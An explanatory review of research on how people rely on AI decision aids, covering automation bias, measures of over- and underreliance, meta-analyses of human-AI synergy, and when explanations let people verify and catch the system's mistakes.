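People can also give up on a system too readily. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, after a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey about people who "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". People are right to lose some trust when an error shows that a system is worse than expected, but they are mistaken to abandon it if it still errs less often than they would without it.

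Lee and See report that trust depends heavily on a system's worst behaviour, and that a small, unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large, constant one. People can allow for a fault they understand. If the biopsy aid always put the risk ten points too high, the doctor could subtract ten, but she couldn't correct for an aid that was occasionally three points out for no apparent reason.

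People who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it isn't. If a system starts out unreliable, people still trust it less after it improves. Some studies found that trust dropped sharply once reliability fell below a certain level, but that level differed between studies (90%, 70% and 60%), so there is no general threshold.

The effect of a fault on trust is greatest at first and then fades roughly exponentially. For example, if half the effect remained after ten cases, a quarter would remain after twenty. An equation of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on automatic controllers.

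Trust may not recover fully, because an operator who switches to manual control no longer sees how the automation performs. A doctor using a decision aid still sees its advice even when she ignores it. But if the aid recommends a biopsy and she doesn't order one, she may never find out that the aid was right.

People's confidence in themselves also affects how much they rely on a system. In one study of a navigation aid, its errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. That could be sensible, because drivers who know the streets can more easily navigate without the aid. But in another experiment, people were more confident in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

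### Anchoring and reassurance

Suppose the doctor would have put a patient's risk at 15%, but she sees the aid's estimate of 40% before she studies the radiograph. She may start from 40% and adjust too little, ending at 35%. Psychologists call this anchoring. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) cites several studies suggesting that explanations can have this effect when people see them before forming their own judgment.

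They also cite evidence that giving an explanation can increase trust in a recommendation, sometimes regardless of the explanation's quality. One reason may be confirmation bias. An explanation that fits what a doctor already believes seems to support her belief, and she can often explain away one that doesn't fit.

Appearance has a similar influence. Lee and See describe studies in which people relied more on a system that pointed out targets when the images were more realistic, and pilots were more likely to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. None of these features shows that the information is correct. A fluent paragraph from a language model might reassure people in the same way, but these studies are too old to have tested this.

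### Measuring reliance

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. Many therefore use a judge-advisor system, in which the person makes an initial decision, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a procedure with two or more steps.

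Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures for this arrangement in 2023. Both leave out the cases where the person and the advice were both right or both wrong at the start:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all cases where she was initially wrong and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept her right answer, out of all cases where she was initially right and the advice was wrong.

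An invented example shows why both are necessary. A doctor makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about biopsies, first with advice alone and then with advice and explanations. To keep the comparison simple, the cases and her initial decisions are the same both times, and she never changes a decision that agrees with the advice.

| Initial decision and advice | Cases | Right at the end, advice only | Right at the end, advice and explanations |
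|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Only the advice right | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 81 |

With explanations, the doctor's accuracy rises from 80% to 81%. Her relative AI reliance rises from 14 in 20 to 18 in 20, but her relative self-reliance falls from 4 in 10 to 1 in 10. She has almost stopped catching the aid's errors, yet her accuracy still rises because the aid is right twice as often as she is when they disagree.

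The doctor alone would be right in 72 cases and the aid alone in 82. So there is augmentation with and without explanations, but never synergy. If she switches correctly in *s* of the 20 cases where only the aid is right, and holds firm in *h* of the 10 where only she is right, her final score is 62 + *s* + *h*. To beat the aid, *h* must be greater than 20 − *s*. With 18 correct switches, she would have to hold firm in at least three of the 10 cases, and she does so in one.

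Accuracy also counts all errors equally. In the scoring for the biopsy example, with ε at 0.3, the penalty is 0.7 for a missed cancer and 0.3 for an unnecessary biopsy. Suppose the four extra corrections all spared healthy patients a biopsy, and the three errors she no longer caught were all missed cancers. The explanations would then gain 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and lose 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so they would do more harm than good despite the higher accuracy.

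A real experiment shows a different pattern. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes. Both measures can be calculated from the published counts. When participants were wrong and the AI's suggestion was right, they switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases, or 42%. When they were right and the suggestion was wrong, they kept their answer in 109 of 203 cases, or 54%. Participants' accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, while the AI alone was right about 78% of the time.

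Underreliance led to more wrong answers than overreliance in the study by Chen and colleagues, although they emphasize overreliance. Participants stayed wrong after right advice in 281 cases and abandoned right answers after wrong advice in 94.

The two-step procedure may change how people behave, because someone who has already committed to an answer is probably less likely to anchor on the advice. In many workplaces the system's answer is on the screen from the start, so these experiments could underestimate overreliance there.

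### What counts as appropriate reliance

Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply the standard until the outcome is known. Under this standard, consulting the best doctor in the world would be inappropriate if she happened to be wrong. They also point out that identical decisions can be graded differently. Suppose two loan applications contain the same information and the system predicts that both applicants will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, following the advice was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, though the lender could not have told them apart.

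They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person follows the system whenever she can expect it to do better than she would, and otherwise relies on herself. This standard can give a very different result from grading by outcome. If the doctor in the example of 100 cases knew only that the aid was right 82% of the time and she was right 72% of the time, her best strategy would be to always follow it. She would then get 82 cases right but catch none of the aid's errors. Her relative self-reliance would be zero, which is a very poor result when graded by outcome, even though her reliance was appropriate given what she knew.

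How well a strategy works depends on what the person knows, and Fok and Weld distinguish several possibilities. Someone who knows only how well she and the aid have each performed in the past can at best match the better of the two. Someone who also recognises difficult cases may do better. For example, an experienced photographer overrides automatic exposure in snow because she knows it often fails there. The advice can also help a person decide when to rely on the aid. If an aid hardly ever recommends a biopsy for a healthy patient, the doctor can accept its positive recommendations and concentrate on the negative ones.

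So a strategy can be appropriate given the aid's track record but inappropriate given everything on the screen, as when a doctor follows the aid without looking at last year's radiograph. Anyone who grades a person by strategy has to decide what information that person should have used.

Relying on an AI appropriately doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let them recognise every correct answer. Both accept its answer whenever it is right and work alone whenever it is wrong, so their outcome-graded reliance is almost perfect. On the images they classify alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so Avery's overall accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

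For this reason Fok and Weld recommend that researchers concentrate on overall performance. That is the right final test if the measure accounts for how serious different errors are, but it doesn't show where the gains and losses came from. The judge-advisor measures do, even though they grade by outcome. Over many cases, a relative self-reliance of 10% shows that a doctor is not catching the aid's errors, but not whether she could have caught them with the information she had.

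### Why questionnaires are not enough

A questionnaire about trust is much easier to run than a judge-advisor experiment, but its answers can mislead. The students in Skitka's experiment estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. A researcher who only asked their opinions might have concluded that they were too sceptical.

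Lee and See cite the opposite discrepancy, in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids in practice. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may also trust a system greatly just because it agrees with her, which does not show that she can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Measured trust also depends on how the question is worded. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw text explanations rated the system's reliability at 4.7 before the session and 5.6 afterwards. Their average rating for trust went from 5.2 to 4.9, a fall small enough to be due to chance. Asking only about reliability would have suggested that the explanations made people more trusting, which the direct question about trust did not show.

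Questionnaires can still show why people behave as they do, or whether they would want to use a system again.

### What reduces overreliance

Telling people to be careful has not worked well. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same kind of flight task, alone or in pairs. Some were told they must check all of the aid's output, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each of its directives. Neither the instructions, the prompt, nor working in pairs significantly reduced errors.

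Training about automation bias worked better. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 (64%) after ordinary training. The training had no effect on omission errors, possibly because people can check a wrong instruction but get no cue when the aid misses an event.

Practice without the automation may help with omissions. Lee and See describe a simulation in which participants monitored an engine themselves for ten minutes, without the automation's help, and were then substantially better at noticing when the automation failed.

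Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think when they might otherwise accept advice quickly and intuitively. For example, an aid might hide its risk score until the doctor has recorded her own estimate. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they can reduce overreliance. Raees and Papangelis also class cognitive forcing and second opinions among the interventions with a positive influence.

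Fok and Weld note that checking a system's advice takes more mental effort, slows decisions or leaves users less satisfied. One extra minute per radiograph would take an hour a day from a radiologist who reads 60 a day. That time is well spent when errors have serious consequences and the doctor has some way to find them. People seem to weigh this themselves. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to overrely on a system when a correct answer is worth much more to them than the effort of checking.

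More recent evidence is less encouraging. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of support. Two kinds were meant to encourage reflection. One asked participants for their own input, including their confidence, and the other asked them questions about the AI's suggestion. Neither significantly improved accuracy. Showing the AI's confidence did, but showing uncertainty had no effect in a study reviewed by Raees and Papangelis.

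Chen and colleagues' results warrant caution. Each group had only 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants always received the support on their third attempt at a question, so its effect is hard to separate from that of thinking again. The abstract also includes significant gains from text explanations and a chart of past performance, but the results section does not confirm them.

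A reduction in overreliance can also hide an increase in underreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance. A design that made people suspicious of all advice would look successful if only overreliance were measured. In the example of 100 cases, a doctor who ignored the aid would never be misled by it, but she would be right 72 times instead of 80.

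## Do explanations improve the decisions people make with machine advice?

People usually make better decisions with machine advice than without it, but the improvement may come from the advice alone rather than from any explanation given with it. Researchers have pooled the results of several hundred experiments and found that, on average, explanations do not reliably improve decisions. There are some signs that they help when people find out afterwards whether the system was right.

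### The average effect of working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on non-generative AI systems. They included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. This left 74 papers, containing 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a single comparison, and one experiment can supply several, so some later papers are wrong to refer to 370 studies.

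Their effect size, Hedges' *g*, puts results from different tasks on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. A small correction is applied for experiments with few participants. Suppose doctors working alone average 70% and doctors with an aid average 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then *g* is 6.4 ÷ 10 = 0.64. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with the aid does better than about 74% of those without it. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the same *g* would mean a gain of only 3.2 points.

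*AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), by the same researchers, examines generative AI. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Experiments no longer had to test the AI alone to be included, so only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, can show whether there was synergy.

| Comparison | 2024, mostly non-generative AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
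| Person with AI against person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone (synergy) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Both analyses found clear augmentation but, on average, the opposite of synergy.

The augmentation figures may be too high. In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when small experiments that find no benefit go unpublished. Neither analysis found clear evidence of this problem for synergy.

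### What explanations added

In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a detectable difference to augmentation or synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give explanations and confidence displays less attention and study how to divide the work between people and machines.

The 2026 analysis found larger augmentation when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). If explanations made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about twice in a thousand analyses. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as exploratory. They report no similar association with synergy.

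The two analyses may differ because the second had five times as many effect sizes for augmentation and could detect smaller differences. The systems had also changed. A language model can explain its answer in sentences, and users can often ask it questions about that answer, so the two sets of experiments may have tested different kinds of explanation.

AI agents also did most of the second analysis, screening 15,495 records, selecting 2,403 papers for a closer look, keeping 420 and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call "a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study". Another agent, built on a different family of models, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers.

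These checks are reassuring about the overall averages, since misreading a few of the 420 papers would change them little. The result for explanations is less certain because it also depends on the agents' judgment of which systems gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger, independent audits of this kind of coding.

### Better than the person but worse than the machine

An explanation can increase augmentation without producing synergy. The 2024 analysis illustrates this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone, participants were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time.

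People could have achieved that result without catching any AI errors. Someone who copied the AI's answer on a random 78% of the reviews and decided alone on the rest would average 0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55 = 69%. If she had copied only half the answers, she would have averaged 64%. So an explanation that only persuaded her to copy 78% of the answers instead of half would raise her accuracy by five points, and she would still do worse than the AI.

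People who copy an AI's answers at random will score somewhere between their own accuracy and the AI's, so they can't beat the better of the two. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, participants scored 81% alone and the AI scored 73%. Together they scored 90%, so the participants must have had some idea of when to follow the AI.

These two tasks fit a wider pattern in the 2024 analysis. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though much better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

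Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a condition for synergy. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never changes an answer that agrees with the AI's. Then the pair is more accurate than the AI alone only if the person is right more often than wrong when overriding it.

They applied their analysis to seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The last two columns below, calculated from their published counts, show how often clinicians who were initially wrong switched to correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often those who were initially right resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance).

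| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Signs of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
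| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

Clinicians did better with the AI in all seven, but synergy occurred only in the last three, where they had started out more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

The counts suggest instead that clinicians in those four datasets lost more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. When the AI was wrong, they kept at least 84% of their right answers. With the heart traces, they overrode the AI correctly 71 times and wrongly 102 times. Committing to a diagnosis first may have made them reluctant to change it. The AI was simulated in five of the seven datasets, including all four without synergy, so the clinicians may behave differently with a product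 they use every day.

An explanation can therefore help by persuading people to accept good advice or by showing them which advice to reject. Persuasion is enough for augmentation when the AI performs better than the person, but it doesn't help people recognize bad advice and may make that harder. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of participants who saw only the AI's prediction did better than the AI, and the share was lower among those who saw explanations written to persuade.

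### Learning whether the advice was right

People may need to see how past cases turned out before they can use an explanation to judge whether advice is reliable. Suppose the biopsy aid's heatmap sometimes highlights a metal marker beside the patient instead of the lung. A doctor who learns the correct diagnosis after each case could notice that the aid is often wrong on those images. She would be less likely to notice this from the heatmaps alone.

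Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that participants usually didn't have this opportunity. The typical experiment had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the right answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 papers included any conditions with outcome feedback.

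The results depended on the combination of feedback and explanations:

- **Explanations without feedback** went with negative synergy (*g* = −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11), based on 148 effect sizes.
- **Explanations with feedback** had a positive estimate (*g* = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and there were only 24 effect sizes.

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check the AI's reliability.

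The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The interval includes zero, so explanations with feedback might produce no synergy at all. None of the experiments varied only feedback, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adding each characteristic from the 2024 analysis in turn, and the direction of the results held. This makes it less likely that one of those characteristics alone explains the results, but it can't rule out a difference that nobody recorded.

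In three experiments with case-by-case data, participants learned to follow a more accurate AI over time only when they had informative cues. Most experiments report only an average over all cases, which mixes decisions made before people have learned anything with decisions made afterwards. If learning matters, such averages understate what an experienced user could achieve.

Researchers can easily give feedback in a laboratory because they already know the answers. At work, feedback may come late or be unreliable, and Berger and colleagues note that people then learn less from it. A hospital could send biopsy results to the doctors who used the aid, but those doctors would still hear little about the patients they didn't refer.

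### What an average can hide

The experiments' results vary far more than chance would explain. In both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, *I*², which estimates the share of variation between results that does not come from chance differences in who took part, was above 92% for both augmentation and synergy. Some combinations did much better than the average and others much worse, so an average of −0.23 or −0.35 is a poor prediction for any particular decision aid.

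Sorting the experiments by a characteristic, such as whether the AI gave explanations, can account for some of this variation. But the characteristics overlap. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited through crowdwork websites gained less from AI than other participants. If the experiments with explanations used fewer crowdworkers, explanations would look more useful than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues examined each characteristic separately, so they could not rule this out.

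Comparing "explanation" with "no explanation" also groups together things that may have little in common, such as a heatmap on a skin lesion and a highlighted phrase in a hotel review. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments with text and found results so different that an average would describe neither. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. Explanations helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they offered almost nothing that people couldn't already see for themselves.

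Even experts may not benefit from explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people across 16 conditions in which an AI gave advice with explanations. In the one dataset with expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice brought no improvement. Combining the AI's judgments with ones people made without seeing its advice raised accuracy by three percentage points. This method beat advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 conditions. It did worse in some comparisons involving fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time, so their judgments added little. An organisation that only wants more accurate answers may gain more from changing how it combines judgments than from providing explanations.

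Most of these experiments measured how well people chose between a few options, often by overall accuracy. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from tasks of this kind. An explanation that helped doctors avoid a few disastrous errors could be worth having even if their overall accuracy stayed the same. These results also can't show whether explanations help an engineer repair a model or a patient challenge a decision.

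### Experiments that leave the task unclear

Pooling results also cannot correct weaknesses in the original experiments. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers in many of these experiments blame participants for bad decisions without having given them enough information to make good ones. They judge an experiment by whether a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best response using only the information that participants received.

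They illustrate this with an imaginary experiment. Participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights, and every wrong decision costs them 50 cents. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late, and the researchers say it is 80% accurate. People who also see an explanation follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, so the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

But the participants don't know how often flights are late. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, 80% of its warnings are right. If only one flight in ten is late, then out of every 100 flights the AI flags 8 late ones and 18 punctual ones, so only 8 of its 26 warnings (31%) are right. Participants therefore can't tell whether booking a flight despite a warning is a mistake, as in the first case, or sensible, as in the second.

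In the imaginary experiment, the AI also shows its confidence in each prediction. That would solve the problem if people knew what the number referred to, but the instructions don't specify whether it is the chance that this prediction is right or how often the AI is right about flights of this kind.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies from the survey by Lai and colleagues, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information to identify the best response in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. Four were described too vaguely to tell. Only seven of the 39 clearly judged participants by the same scoring used to reward them. A participant who receives a flat fee, for example, has to guess whether the researchers care more about false alarms or missed cases.

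The criticism doesn't invalidate the comparisons of accuracy in the pooled analyses. If researchers assign people to conditions at random and the group with explanations is more accurate, the explanations caused the difference in that experiment. But the difference doesn't show that the other group reasoned badly, so claims that people performed poorly because they were biased or relied too much on the AI need stronger evidence.

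People at work rarely know the exact odds, but they bring their own knowledge and goals, so withholding the odds from participants doesn't make an experiment more realistic. A doctor has some idea of how common lung cancer is among her patients and how bad it would be to miss a case. A crowdworker judging flights for the first time has to guess how likely each outcome is and how much a mistake matters, and different people will guess differently. Hullman and colleagues accept that participants may know things the researchers didn't tell them, and recommend recording participants' independent judgments and including these in the analysis.

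They also recommend simulating an ideal participant before running the experiment. If the ideal participant scores the same with and without the explanation, no real participant could use the information in it to do better, so the experiment cannot show how well people use explanations.

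## When does an explanation help a person catch the system's mistakes?

On average, explanations do not reliably improve people's decisions, but some kinds work much better than others. Fok and Weld argue that this is because an explanation helps someone decide a single case only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. An account of how the system reached the answer usually doesn't let her verify it. Their claim covers only decisions on individual cases, so the same account might still help an engineer find a fault in the model.

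### Checking a maze

Fok and Weld's main example is a system that tells people whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. With only a yes or no answer, a person must either solve the maze herself or decide blindly whether to believe the system. If the system also highlights a path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

In an invented example, a person has to find a way through 100 mazes, each of which takes her five minutes to solve. The system suggests a path for every maze, and 80 of the paths are correct. She needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes about 33 minutes and solving the 20 mazes with wrong paths takes 100, so she finishes in about 133 minutes instead of 500 and accepts no wrong paths.

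If each check took four and a half minutes, she would need 550 minutes and would do better to ignore the system. Suppose she needs *s* minutes to solve a maze and *k* minutes to check a path, and the system is right with probability *p*. Checking first takes *k* + (1 − *p*)*s* minutes on average, so it saves time when *k* is less than *ps*. In this example, a check must take less than 0.8 × 5 = 4 minutes. Even a system that was right only 10% of the time would save her a little time, because a check would have to take less than 30 seconds and she needs 20. This is why Fok and Weld think that explanations people can check may be useful even when the system is less accurate than its user.

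NP-complete problems in computer science have a similar property. Nobody has found a fast method for solving every large example, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Sudoku on very large grids is one of these problems. The comparison with mazes is only an analogy, because computers solve ordinary mazes easily, but it fits people well, who search a large maze slowly and check a marked path quickly.

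A person can confirm that a maze has a solution by checking that the highlighted path is legal, but an illegal path does not rule out a legal one elsewhere. If the system answers that no path exists, it has nothing to highlight. Similarly, a radiologist can examine a shadow that an aid has marked, but if the aid finds nothing, she has to search the whole image to catch a miss.

A small change to the question can also remove the benefit. Suppose the person must decide which of three exits is closest to the start, and the system draws a path to one of them. Fok and Weld expect this to help little, because the drawing doesn't show routes to the other two. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would produce synergy. That seems too optimistic, because the person could compare the lengths of the three paths but would have to trust that the system had found the shortest path to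 each exit.

### Why a list of influential features is hard to check

Fok and Weld contrast the maze with a forecast of whether a defendant will commit another crime. The system might rate a man as high risk and list his age (22) and his three earlier arrests as the main influences. A judge can confirm both facts, but that does not show that the forecast is right, because the explanation only describes what the model gave weight to.

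The outcome also depends on events that haven't happened yet, such as whether the man finds work. If six in ten people with his record reoffend, a forecast that all ten will is wrong about four of them, and no explanation could show which four because nothing in the record does.

A feature list or heatmap can sometimes expose a mistake, such as when the heatmap highlights a metal marker instead of the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely leads to better decisions. The system may make a mistake for a plausible reason, and then nothing looks wrong. It may also reach the right diagnosis for a bad reason, and then the doctor could reject a correct answer. Even when she is right to doubt the system, she has to work out the diagnosis herself.

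How easily a person can check an answer from highlighted text depends on the task. If a user asks when a bridge opened and the system highlights "opened in 1932" in a reliable encyclopedia, she can confirm the answer from those words alone. If the system classifies a book review as positive and highlights "a charming first chapter", she still has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the reviewer liked the book.

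She also has to know enough about the task. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) presents a theoretical analysis in which people without any knowledge of the task can learn from explanations how a model sorts cases, but not when the model is wrong. Someone who didn't know that a path must not cross a wall could not check the maze.

Psychologists had already studied a similar question: when can a group member who has the right answer persuade the others? The member can do so if the answer is demonstrable, as it is in a mathematical puzzle. For an answer to be demonstrable, the group must share the same rules and have enough information to reach a solution. The others must be able to recognise the right answer, and the member who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to show them. The forecast about the defendant is not demonstrable, because nobody in the courtroom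 has enough information.

### Explanations that persuade

In almost all of the many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations help, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so they could improve just by agreeing with it more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed the AI's advantage by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

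The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks and analysed about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which for the reviews were highlighted words or phrases. No automatic method at the time could write reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so the researchers adapted them from a test preparation book.

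On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw highlights explaining the answer were right 88% of the time. In the other two tasks, every group that had the AI also did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

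For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out. An explanation that only argues for an answer tends to have both effects, because it makes the answer more convincing even when it is wrong.

The book reviews were an exception, because highlights improved performance on the AI's mistakes by 5% compared with showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could classify these reviews correctly without help. Participants also learned the right answer after each review, so they may have noticed obvious mistakes and relied on the AI less. This fits Fok and Weld's thesis, since people who can easily judge a review themselves can also check the AI's answer.

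Fok and Weld, who both took part in this research, later compared 29 tasks from published experiments. They credit explanations with producing synergy in only five, including a maze task, and judge that people could check the explanations in all five. They already knew the results when they made these judgments, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Their list is also open to dispute, because one of the five appears to be a trivia experiment that Bansal and colleagues had counted among those where the AI would have done better alone.

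### Making the check cheaper

People may accept wrong advice because checking it is too much trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people.

Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, slightly less often than people in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall.

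The first experiment, with 340 people, compared three sizes of maze. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance by an estimated 0.16 in small mazes, 0.92 in medium ones and 1.74 in large ones, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. Only the result for large mazes was clearly different from zero, and in those mazes the highlighted path also made people's final answers more accurate. The difference between sizes makes sense if people weigh the effort involved, because a highlighted path saves hardly any work in a small maze but a great deal in one of 50 by 50 squares.

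Another 170 people received the same paths as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained all the information needed to check the answer, but participants had to trace each step on the maze themselves. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried making errors impossible to miss by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, but the result is evidence against the idea that people always overrely to some extent.

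In an experiment with 114 people using large mazes, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to read or that came with harder mazes.

These results support the view that people overrely partly because they choose where to spend effort. But the setting was unusually favourable because every mistake was visible. A doctor cannot count on that, since an aid might highlight a real shadow but misidentify it, and no choice of colours would reveal the error.

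### Two opinions about a used car

The AI systems in these experiments were simulated or much weaker than current ones. Newer systems can write fluent explanations and assess several kinds of data, which might make their mistakes easier to spot. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars.

Each participant used photographs and technical details to judge whether the asking price was reasonable in 16 car listings. The language model GPT-5.1 advised them, having assessed each car from the photographs alone, from the details alone and from both together. Everyone saw the overall verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. The researchers selected listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

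| What participants saw | Right decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Explanations raised the share of right decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for people who saw all three. The average gain of 2.9 points was only just statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues describe the gain as an increase in appropriate reliance, which they measured by whether the final decision was right.

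The gain came from people following more of the advice, three-quarters of which was right, rather than from catching more mistakes. With explanations, they followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Someone who had followed all the advice would have scored 75%, eight points more than the best group.

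Showing the separate verdicts had a clearer downside. People followed correct advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, showing the separate verdicts would lead to fewer correct decisions when the AI was right less than about 55% of the time.

Almost all of this effect came from listings where the two verdicts agreed. When people saw the agreement, they overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5% when they didn't see it. But agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Even without this selection, agreement between two verdicts from the same model would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts, because the model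 could make the same mistake twice.

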